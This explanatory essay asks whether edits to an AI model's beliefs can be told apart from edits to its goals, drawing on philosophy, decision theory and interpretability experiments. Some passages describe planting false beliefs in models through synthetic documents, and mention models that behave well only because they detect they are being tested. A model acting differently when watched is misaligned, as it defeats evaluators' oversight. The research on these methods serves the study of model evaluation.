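# Separating edits to what a model believes from edits to what it wants

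## What are a model's beliefs and goals, and how can each be edited?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, but other models control robots or find their way through mazes. People who study these systems often explain a model's behaviour as they would a person's, by what it believes and what it wants. If that explanation is right, anyone who wants different behaviour can change either the model's beliefs (what it takes to be true) or its goals (what it pursues for its own sake). Researchers attempt both, and the resulting behaviour can look identical. It remains unsettled whether the two kinds of change are really separate inside a neural network, the type of program that nearly all current AI models are. The question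 draws on philosophy, decision theory and experiments on networks.

In this work, "belief" and "goal" refer to states defined by their role in producing behaviour. This usage leaves open whether anything is conscious.

### Fitting the world and changing it

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* credits to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, among others. If someone believes it is raining when it isn't, the belief is false and should be corrected. If they want it to rain, their desire is unsatisfied rather than false, and only rain would satisfy it.

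*Direction of Fit*, an essay on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, describes a robot that starts each handshake with an expectation and revises it on contact. A single parameter sets how much it revises. When the parameter is low, the robot doesn't revise its expectation, and its grip is firm and forceful, so the other person's hand has to conform. When the parameter is high, the robot revises completely and its grip goes limp. The same internal state therefore works like a desire at the low setting and like a belief at the high one. At a middle setting it presumably does some of both, so it may not be possible to sort such states cleanly into beliefs and desires. Philosophers have raised related concerns about people. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject defining the two by direction of fit, and some theorists argue for "besires",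 single states that act as both.

A second definition of belief has had more influence on experiments. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defines a belief as information decoupled from any motivation. For example, the information that there is coffee in the next room is useful both to an agent that wants to drink it and to one that wants to pour it down the sink. A reflex is not a belief in this sense, because its trigger always leads to the same response.

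Dennett allowed that even thermostats have beliefs, though they are a marginal case because a thermostat's temperature reading feeds a single switch. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a thermostat as representing the temperature as, say, 60 degrees and aiming for 70. Warming the sensor by hand changes the represented temperature, while turning down the dial changes the target. Either change turns the heating off.

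### Coffee and tea

Decision theory makes the same point with numbers. Its standard account of rational choice has three components, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists as a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. Utility is a number measuring how much the agent prefers an outcome. Probability measures how strongly the agent believes that the world is in a given state. The rule tells the agent to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total:

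$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $a$ is an action, $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $p(s)$ is the agent's probability for the state, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking the action in that state.

An agent is choosing between two rooms. It believes the left room has a 0.8 probability of holding coffee and a 0.2 probability of being empty, and it is certain that the right room holds tea. It values coffee at 10, tea at 6, and an empty room at 0. The expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for going left and 6 for going right, so the agent goes left. Two different edits would make it go right instead.

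| | Probability of coffee on the left | Value of coffee | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | left |
| Belief edit | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | right |
| Goal edit | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | right |

An observer sees the agent switch doors in both cases. The agent goes left only when the probability of coffee times its value is more than 6. With the value at 10, any probability below 0.6 makes it switch; with the probability at 0.8, any value below 7.5 does. A change to the decision procedure, which turns beliefs and preferences into an action, could also cause the switch. For example, a bug could stop the agent from considering the left door while leaving the probability and the value unchanged. A belief edit is therefore an intervention whose effects a change in belief can explain, with preferences and the decision procedure held fixed. A goal edit is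 defined the same way, except that preferences change and beliefs stay fixed. The formal conditions for each kind of edit need more care.

The example also shows how a belief edit can look like a goal edit. The original agent was heading for the left room, so in one sense the left room was its goal, but it wanted to be there only for the coffee. Such an instrumental goal depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so it can disappear when those beliefs change, even if the agent's ultimate goal stays the same.

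Nobody wrote numbers like 0.8 or 10 into a language model, so the scheme may not apply to one. Decision theorists disagree about what a utility function is. Some think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others regard it as a convenient summary of an agent's choices. An engineer who hopes to edit a goal inside a network is assuming something closer to the first view, since a summary of behaviour can't be edited directly.

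There is now decent behavioural evidence for belief in language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models sixteen differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether one number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hase and colleagues had found only limited belief-like qualities in the models of 2021.

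Most of the decision prompts in that experiment stated the payoffs. One version offered a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not, which is worth taking when $2p - (1-p) > 0$, or when the probability is above one third. Another told the model to act if the probability was above one third. The strongest models treated the two versions alike, but weaker ones often required a higher probability when the problem was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this. Risk aversion is a preference, so the ambiguity in the two-doors example also appears in real data. Because the prompts supplied the goal, the experiment is much better evidence that language models have beliefs than that they have goals of their own. Attempts to measure a model's own goals usually assume a utility function and check how well it predicts behaviour,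 though *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) favours judging the agent relative to its own beliefs, because an agent with false beliefs can appear to have no goal.

### Places to intervene in a network

A neural network transforms numbers through a series of steps called layers. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input. A language model's input is text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. Each token has a long list of activations, called the residual stream, that each layer updates in turn. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a probability for each possible next token.

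The easiest way to intervene is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. This changes the activations but not the weights. Steering changes the activations directly. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the experimenter collects activations from two contrasting groups of examples, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector $v$. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the remaining layers process the result.

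Changes to the weights last longer. Finetuning trains the model further on new material and usually changes many weights by small amounts. Knowledge editing targets a single factual statement, and some methods calculate a small change to particular weights without any training.

These places to intervene are related. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes steering vectors and direct weight edits in a single mathematical framework and, as its title suggests, connects both to prompts. If a prompt, a vector and a weight change can have much the same effect, knowing where someone intervened reveals little about whether they changed a belief or a goal.

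The most common tool for looking inside a model is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains it with a probe for truth. The trainer feeds the model many sentences and labels the resulting activations true for sentences like "China is bigger than the Vatican" and false for sentences like "Russia is smaller than Hungary." The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences. If it can sort new sentences correctly, the activations must carry information that correlates with truth, though it may only be information about something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

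Chalmers wants to take this much further with a programme he calls propositional interpretability, which would read a network's propositional attitudes off its internal workings. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a statement about the world, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or supposing it for the sake of argument. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of everything important that a system currently judges and pursues. His toy log for a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and the move.

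Finding the right concepts inside a network would not be enough to tell what it believes from what it wants. The concepts of war and of a particular country might be active both in a system that has concluded that war has broken out there and in one that is trying to start it. Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that safety work needs to identify the attitude as well as the content. He also suggests that activations would hold the attitudes in play at a given moment, while weights would hold the standing ones, like a person's knowledge of capital cities during sleep. But he concedes that probing, which works reasonably well for belief-like states, does not obviously extend to goals. A trainer can label sentences true or false by checking the world, but has no comparable way to label what a network wants.

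Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can establish even what a model believes. People can accept a statement, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence, and a probe trained on labelled sentences is too coarse to detect the difference. They conclude that researchers also have to observe behaviour across many contexts. This is sensible, but relying on behaviour brings back the problem with the doors.

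Their worry also arises in attempts to edit beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, sort the existing methods into prompting, direct editing of weights, and finetuning. Finetuning includes synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that all presuppose the chosen claim. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B false statements in its prompt, for instance that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When the unmodified model went along with such a claim, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger also translated its mid-layer activations into words as it processed text that took the claims for granted, and terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than they did with no claim in the prompt. The model thus seemed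 to accept the claims without believing them. After training on documents about ten thousand other invented facts, each document preceded by its fact, the model acted on new false statements without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%.

Methods for editing goals are less neatly catalogued than methods for editing beliefs. Developers state an objective in the prompt, finetune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or reward that behaviour during training. They also use synthetic documents to instil values, so the same technique can edit both beliefs and goals.

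### Why it matters which one changed

Suppose the coffee in the left room belongs to somebody else, and the developers want the agent to stop taking it. They discover that 0.8 was an overestimate and correct it to 0.5. The agent now goes right, and the problem seems to be over. Then someone puts another pot of that person's coffee in the corridor, in plain view. To the agent with the corrected belief this is a certain 10 against 6, and it takes the coffee. The agent that values coffee at 5 still goes for the tea. Correcting a belief closes one route to a bad goal and leaves the system free to find others. (New circumstances of this sort can also serve as tests of which side an edit changed.)

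A false belief has a different weakness, because the agent keeps encountering evidence against it. Suppose the correct probability was 0.8 and the developers planted the 0.5. The agent then smells coffee in the corridor, which is four times as likely if there is coffee in the left room as if there isn't. Its even odds become four to one, which brings the probability back to 0.8, and it goes left again. No evidence of coffee would send the agent whose valuation changed back to the left room, because even if it were certain the coffee was there, the room would be worth only 5 to it.

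Language models show something like this fragility. Sutradhar and Roger had a simulated user ask the model whether it was sure, then insist that authoritative references stated the opposite. The beliefs installed through the prompt held up less well than those installed by finetuning on documents about the single fact in question. Finetuning can also fail. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model believes what its trainers inserted. It cites *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025), which found that insertion is especially likely to fail when the claim is implausible.

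Sometimes the purpose of planting a false belief is to study the model. A model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested, so evaluators would like to make it believe it is in ordinary use and then see what it does. This works only if the edit leaves the model's goals unchanged. An edit leaks if it is aimed at beliefs but also changes goals, or the reverse, and there are signs that this happens. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing a hidden quirk of behaviour. The average strength of its preferences between pairs of items fell from 65.3 to 33.4, on a scale where 0 is a coin toss and 100 is a firm choice every time. Some change in preferences was to be expected, because the documents described conduct as well as facts. But the training was not meant to weaken preferences in general,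 and an evaluator who had used it to plant a belief would have ended up studying a model with different preferences from the original.

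## What would count as changing only one of them?

The training that gave Qwen3-14B a hidden quirk also weakened its preferences, which looks like leakage. To call it leakage, though, one needs an account of what an edit without any would look like. A simple one starts by writing a system's behaviour as

$$\text{behaviour} = D(B, U)$$

where $B$ stands for the system's beliefs, $U$ for its preferences and $D$ for its decision procedure. For the agent choosing between coffee and tea, $B$ contains the probability of coffee and $U$ the values of the drinks.

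A belief edit is clean if some replacement $B'$, with $U$ and $D$ unchanged, predicts the edited system's behaviour across a wide range of decision problems, including problems not used to work out $B'$. A goal edit is clean if some replacement $U'$, with $B$ and $D$ unchanged, meets the same test. In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) draws this distinction within decision theory, calling a change in an option's expected value doxastic if it comes from the agent's probabilities and valuational if it comes from the underlying values.

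New problems matter because a single choice is too easy to explain. The pot of coffee in the corridor was one such problem. Another is a choice between tea and a bet that wins the agent a slice of cake if there is coffee in the left room. The agent values the cake at 10.

| | Left room or tea | Corridor coffee or tea | Bet or tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | left room | coffee | bet |
| Probability lowered to 0.5 | tea | coffee | tea |
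| Value of coffee lowered to 5 | tea | tea | bet |
| Bug hides the left door | tea | coffee | bet |

All three altered agents avoid the left room, but no two of them make the same pair of further choices.

The bug in the last row changes neither $B$ nor $U$, which is why $D$ has to be separate. Real faults are rarely this easy to classify. Suppose the coffee is behind a locked door, the key is ten moves away, and damage to the agent leaves it able to plan only five moves ahead. It stops fetching the key. An observer who assumes that its planning is intact could conclude that it no longer believes the key opens the door, or that it no longer wants coffee. Both explanations fail if the agent fetches the key when it is close by. The observer might then say that the agent has become impatient, which is a change in preference. A long corridor with signs would help test this, because an impatient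 agent would refuse the walk, while a poor planner could follow the signs.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also split behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and prove that behaviour alone does not determine the split.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure all three parts in the language model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a small grid, collecting a key and passing a locked door on the way to a goal. Probes estimated what it believed about its position, the key and the door, and its moves served to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value it lost by not making the best move according to these estimates:

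$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a))]$$

Here $q$ is the estimated belief, $g$ is the inferred value of a state, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, and the unprimed $a$ is the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The beliefs the probes read became less precise over the same interval, so better beliefs don't seem to explain the smaller gap.

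A change in $D$ might explain it, but the evidence is weak. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so they did not hold $U$ fixed. The fitted values also predicted only 29% and 45% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Three individual failures are easier to interpret, because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

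### Storage, causal effect and prediction

Someone who says a network's beliefs and goals are separate might mean it stores them in different places. They might also mean that an intervention can change one without the other, or that describing the two separately helps predict behaviour. None of these claims implies the others.

A program could store probabilities in one file and utilities in another but never read either one. The two would be completely separate in storage, but changing a file would have no effect, and the contents would not help anyone predict what the program does.

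The reverse is also possible. Suppose a program stores the value of coffee, 10, and its probability, 0.8, only as their sum, 10.8, and their difference, 9.2. Neither stored number is a belief or a value, but adding 0.1 to the sum and subtracting 0.1 from the difference raises the probability to 0.9 and leaves the value at 10. An engineer can therefore change either quantity alone, although the program stores them together. These edits would still work if the program followed its calculation one time in a hundred and otherwise chose at random, but knowing the two quantities would then barely help to predict its next choice.

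Neural networks probably resemble this program more than the one with two files. According to *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, a network has no particular spot for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The fact emerges from how the whole network transforms its activations. That is a reason to doubt that beliefs and wants are stored separately, but they could still have separate causal effects.

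Claims about causal effects depend on how complicated a translation one allows between the network's numbers and the quantities of interest. In the example, the translation was addition and subtraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. An investigator could then "find" separate beliefs and goals in a network that had neither. Most studies allow only linear translations, roughly those that multiply by fixed numbers and add. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. Allowing only linear translations therefore seems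 a sensible, though unproven, working assumption.

We can also predict a system's actions by attributing beliefs and values to it even when it contains neither to edit. Suppose we ran the coffee agent's calculation for a thousand situations, recorded the chosen action for each, and deleted the calculation. We could still predict every entry in the list from the agent's supposed beliefs and values. But the list contains no probability to lower, and rewriting one entry changes only that action, not the others that the supposed belief should affect.

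*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a dog that whines at the door and then, once outside, plays in the garden. The dog may have wanted its owner to believe that it needed the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. Both explanations predict the whining. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation seems better. According to the paper, in the worst case there may be no fact about which attribution of beliefs and goals to current language models is correct.

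The grid experiment shows how far these properties can diverge in practice. Okcu and colleagues could read fairly well, from the model's activations late in its reasoning, how decided it was about its next move. Yet adding a steering vector to those activations produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, as often as a random vector did. The researchers point out that the information might still play a causal role that their interventions missed. The model's reports of belief helped predict when it was about to abandon a good move, raising the score from 0.273 to 0.334 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of its reports was correct.

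The definition of a clean edit requires separate causal effects and uses prediction to test for them. It sets no condition on storage.

### Goals that depend on beliefs

A belief edit that removes an instrumental goal, such as getting to the left room, is not leaking into the agent's wants, because $D(B', U)$ predicts the change. A clean belief edit only has to preserve the goals an agent pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals may change a great deal. For example, an assistant that wrongly comes to believe its company has moved its files will look for different folders and ask different people for access, but it will do so in pursuit of the same goal.

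Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the proposal that people always maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. He compares it with three models. One explains every change in preference by new information, another also allows changes in the agent's prior beliefs, and only the most general allows changes in the agent's fundamental desires. On the first two models, no change in an agent's preferences is a goal edit.

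Learning can, however, change what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a man falls ill after eating oysters, blames them, and can no longer stand them. His doctor later convinces him that he had caught a virus from his children, but oysters still disgust him. His new belief gives him no reason to avoid oysters, so his preference itself must have changed, even though a belief may have started the change. Likewise, if training a network on facts shifts preferences that those facts give no reason to shift, the training has changed its preferences directly as well as its beliefs, and correcting the facts later may not undo this.

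### Beliefs about what is good

The definition is harder to apply to beliefs about value. Suppose an edit convinces an agent that drinking coffee is wrong, and the agent stops drinking it. The edit changed one of the agent's beliefs, but it may also have changed what the agent wants.

The philosopher David Lewis discussed a human case in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999). A department must hire either Neiss, who is an old friend and a pleasant colleague, or Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. One member votes for Meane because they believe hiring him would be good. A belief seems to have overridden a desire. Lewis, who defended the view, named after David Hume, that only desires move people to act, replied that some desires are warm and others cold, and that the voter acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

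His opponents might answer that wanting something simply is believing it to be good. Lewis gave this "desire as belief" thesis a precise form:

$$V(A) = P(A^{\circ})$$

$V(A)$ is how much a rational agent desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P(A^{\circ})$ is the probability it assigns to $A$ being good. If $V(A) = P(A^{\circ})$ held for a system, with $A^{\circ}$ fixed for all agents, the system's beliefs would determine its desires. It would then be impossible to change its goals without changing its beliefs.

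Lewis published a simpler version of his refutation in 1996. If an agent learns that $A$ is true, then by the thesis its desire for $A$ must now equal $P(A^{\circ} \mid A)$, the probability that $A$ is good given that it is true. Lewis also assumed that learning $A$ doesn't change how desirable $A$ is (Invariance). So $P(A^{\circ} \mid A)$ must equal $P(A^{\circ})$, whatever else the agent has learned.

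But the probability that something would be good can easily differ from the probability that it would be good given that it happens. A councillor thinks there is an even chance that the town will build a bridge and an even chance that the bridge would be good, and she regards the two questions as unrelated. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so the probability that the bridge would be good is 1/2, both overall and given that the town builds it. A reliable colleague then tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the combination in which the town doesn't build the bridge and it would not be good, so the other three rise to 1/3 each. The probability that the bridge would be good is now 2/3 overall, but still 1/2 given that the town builds it. The thesis would require her desire for the bridge to equal both numbers. Collins concludes that only agents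 who are already certain, or who are indifferent, can satisfy the thesis.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance. In the decision theory Lewis used, a claim's desirability is how welcome it would be as news, and news matters less to someone who already expects it. A person who is almost sure of surviving the day would not be very excited to hear that they will. As a claim becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of a statement that could never have been false. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof is unsound, since principles Lewis accepted show that its key assumption is false.

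The simple thesis fails even if we reject the proof. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a case in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But the people on board are already nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so the probability that saving both would be good cannot be twice as high. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. If something has an even chance of being good to degree 10 or degree 2, the desire for it should be 6. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory and thinks that both sides should accept it.

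Another reply changes how the agent supposes that $A$ is true. In Lewis's proof, the agent throws out every possibility in which $A$ is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Causal decision theory can instead use imaging, which moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar one in which $A$ is true. Collins proves that the thesis holds under imaging if every possibility is either good or not, with no degrees. He takes $A^{\circ}$ to be the set of possibilities whose nearest neighbour with $A$ true is good, so the probability of $A^{\circ}$ equals the total probability of good possibilities after imaging on $A$. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, had also looked to causal decision theory for a way to avoid Lewis's result. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, objects that Lewis's argument can be reconstructed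 in other formulations of causal decision theory, and that the imaging version has its own problems.

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) let $A^{\circ}$, the proposition that $A$ is good, vary with the agent's state of mind. If "good" means roughly "I approve of it", then what the agent believes when it believes that $A$ is good depends on its own attitudes. Lewis's proof keeps the proposition fixed, so it no longer applies. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy.

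These last two rescues are less threatening to the $D(B, U)$ definition than they first appear. In Collins's proof, the agent's own values determine which possibilities count as good and therefore which proposition $A^{\circ}$ is. Hájek and Pettit's version makes the same sort of allowance. Someone who changed the agent's values would change the proposition along with the desire, so the equation would survive a goal edit. (A belief that one approves of something is also a belief about oneself, and training can alter those too.)

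As Stefánsson and Bradley stress, the dispute is about what rationality requires. A Humean can agree that a rational agent should want what it believes to be good, and still hold that the belief and the desire are separate states. Training isn't guaranteed to make a network rational in this way. The network might learn to describe an outcome as bad and keep choosing it.

### One concept with two uses

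Suppose an agent has learned to find cheese in a maze, and someone alters its representation of cheese so that yellow blocks also activate that representation. The agent now expects mice to gather around yellow blocks, and it also heads for the blocks. The edit changed only one representation, but the agent uses it both to predict and to choose.

A new belief that yellow blocks are cheese would explain all this, so the edit seems so far to have changed only a belief. We can test this by watching what the agent does after it bites into a block. If it wanted cheese and was only mistaken about the block, the taste should put it off, provided it can recognise cheese by taste without relying on the altered representation. If it eats the block happily and looks for more, it seems to have acquired a new goal. But if every way it could discover a mistake depends on the altered representation, there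 may be no difference between being wrong about cheese and wanting something else.

*A Philosophy of Model Editing* suggests that changing a model's factual content could alter what it values by distorting concepts that both depend on. The essay reports no experiment on this, but the mechanism is plausible, since a network that had already learned a concept would probably reuse it for its goals instead of learning it again.

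### Belief and desire in one state

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give moral judgements as a common example of besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires. The judgement that lying is wrong is a belief, and the same state supposedly also motivates the person against lying. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists besire theorists among the main opponents of the view that every intentional action needs a prior desire.

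Humeans reply that beliefs and desires can always exist separately. A severely depressed person may still judge that they ought to ring a friend but feel no inclination to. A besire theorist can respond that depression has destroyed the besire and left an ordinary belief with the same content. Intuition will not settle which account is right for people. In a network, researchers can at least look for an intervention that removes the motivation and leaves the judgement, though failing to find one would show only that the available tools cannot separate them.

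According to Hájek and Pettit, Lewis regarded states "being at once beliefs and desires" (besires) as equivalent to beliefs with necessarily connected desires. His argument is therefore also aimed at besires, and the replies to it apply to them too.

An edit to a besire would change both what the system predicts and what it pursues, so neither $B'$ nor $U'$ alone would account for the result. Such an edit is not clean under the definition, whether it changed one state or two inseparable ones.

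### Where a convention is needed

The definition is enough to classify edits to instrumental goals and besires. Edits to beliefs about value are harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether $U$ can include a general aim of doing whatever is good. If $U$ includes this aim, the edit that turned the agent against coffee gave it new information about how to achieve something it already wanted. The changed belief should then affect more than the agent's own choices, such as its predictions of what a moral critic will condemn or its advice to somebody who wants to do wrong. If the judgement affects only the agent's own choices, calling it a belief explains nothing extra, and it is simpler to count the edit as a goal edit.

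For shared concepts, researchers have to choose how to describe outcomes. In the agent's own categories, it values "cheese" as much as before and has only changed what it counts as cheese. Described from outside, an agent that keeps seeking yellow blocks, even after tasting them, has a new goal. The outside description seems better for safety work, where the concern is what the system will bring about.

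The border between $U$ and $D$ also needs a convention. *A model of non-informational preference change* describes agents whose preferences change without new information because different features of the options come to motivate them. A buyer who used to choose cars by price might start choosing by colour. The buyer may have a new preference, or the decision procedure may have stopped taking price into account. A reasonable convention is to state every feature prominently and ask again. The change belongs in $U$ if the buyer still chooses by colour, and in $D$ if price matters again.

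## Can beliefs and goals be told apart from choices alone?

The corridor coffee and the cake bet could distinguish an agent whose probability had fallen from one whose valuation had fallen, but only on the assumption that a slice of cake is worth 10 to the agent whether or not the left room holds coffee. Without that assumption, an agent that has changed only what it cares about can make exactly the same choices as the belief-edited agent.

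Suppose the agent still gives coffee on the left a probability of 0.8, but now cares 0.625 times as much as before about anything it gets if the left room holds coffee, and 2.5 times as much about anything it gets if the left room is empty. Going left is worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. Tea is worth 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6, the cake bet is worth 5, and the corridor coffee is worth 10. An agent that had kept its old values and lowered the probability to 0.5 would assign the same worth to all four options.

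Evidence doesn't reveal the difference either. The smell of coffee that undid the planted belief raises this agent's probability from 0.8 to about 0.94. The left room is then worth 5.9 and the tea 4.4, so this agent also goes left again.

### When values depend on the state of the world

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the best-known attempt to infer beliefs from choices. Savage described a decision using states of the world, outcomes, and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Only one probability function fits these preferences, and the utility function can vary only in its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

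That seems to settle the matter, but consider someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Umbrella, rain | 4 | 2.5 |
| Umbrella, dry | 1 | 2.5 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0 | 0 |
| No umbrella, dry | 3 | 7.5 |
| Expected utility of umbrella | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility of no umbrella | 1.5 | 1.5 |

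Expected utility uses a probability and a utility only as a product, so we can multiply one by any positive number if we divide the other by it:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original probability function, $q$ is the new one, and the bracket contains the new utility. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) points out that this works for any $q$ that gives every state a positive probability. The new description satisfies all of Savage's axioms, because they concern preferences, which haven't changed.

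Savage's unique probability therefore depends on an implicit assumption as well as the axioms. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the assumption is that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. Such acts can be hard to imagine. As *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) explains, Savage assumed that any outcome of an act in one state could be the outcome in all of them. In the umbrella example, this would include an act that gets you soaked by rain on a dry day.

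It can also be unclear which outcomes have a constant value. Suppose a pound and a dollar will be worth the same if a bill passes, but a dollar will be worth two pounds if it fails. Someone is indifferent between winning a pound if the bill passes and winning a pound if it fails. An observer who assumes that pounds have a constant value concludes that this person gives the bill an even chance. But the person would rather win a dollar if the bill fails than a dollar if it passes, since the first prize is worth two pounds and the second only one. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value therefore concludes that the person gives failure a probability of 2/3.

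Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) discusses a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he gives her death a probability of 0.5. Money is worth its face value to him if she lives, but only the square root of that if she dies, because he would become more cautious. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has probability 0.1 and occurs only if she survives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) than on the other event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). His bets imply opposite views about which event is more likely, which violates one of the axioms. Another axiom excludes a husband who would renounce the world if his wife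 died and find money a burden.

But if grief halved the value of every sum of money, his choices would look normal. He might think her death twice as likely as her survival and still be indifferent between the two bets, so the decision theorist would report even odds.

The same ambiguity affects public policy. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* considers a government that wants people to smoke less. Information could help if smokers think that only heavy smokers get cancer, but nicotine replacement would probably do more if they know the risk and find quitting too hard. The first is something like a belief edit, while the second changes how hard people find it to quit, and the government can't work out which is needed from the number of cigarettes sold.

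### Trading optimism against satisfaction

Savage's theory at least separates outcomes, which have utilities, from states, which have probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, drops this separation and has the agent rank propositions by how welcome they would be as news. Lewis used this theory in his proof, and Broome (1990) gives an introduction to it in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. In one of Broome's examples, the value of "I have a refreshing swim with friends" depends on the chance of cramp, and how bad a cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. In Bolker's version, a proposition can always be divided further in this way, so nothing has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

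Jeffrey's theory also has no artificial gambles, whereas Savage's requires an agent to rank acts that may be impossible, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey considered this a major advantage because his theory doesn't interfere with the agent's actual beliefs about causes. But fewer rankings provide less information about the agent, so preferences determine probabilities and utilities less tightly than in Savage's theory.

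Let $P$ be the probability of a proposition and $V$ its value, with $V$ set to 0 for the proposition that is bound to be true. Bolker proved that the following replacements represent the same preferences:

$$P' = P\,(cV + 1), \qquad V' = \frac{V}{cV + 1}$$

Here $c$ is any number that keeps $cV + 1$ positive for every proposition. (We can also multiply all the values by a positive constant, as in other theories.)

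Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, use the example of Eve, a researcher who has just submitted a paper to a journal. Either Alice or Bob will handle it. Suppose each is equally likely, and the journal accepts the paper with probability 0.8 if Alice handles it and 0.2 if Bob does, and otherwise rejects it. Suppose also that acceptance is worth 1 to Eve and rejection −1. Setting $c$ to 0.5 gives the two columns on the right.

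| | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
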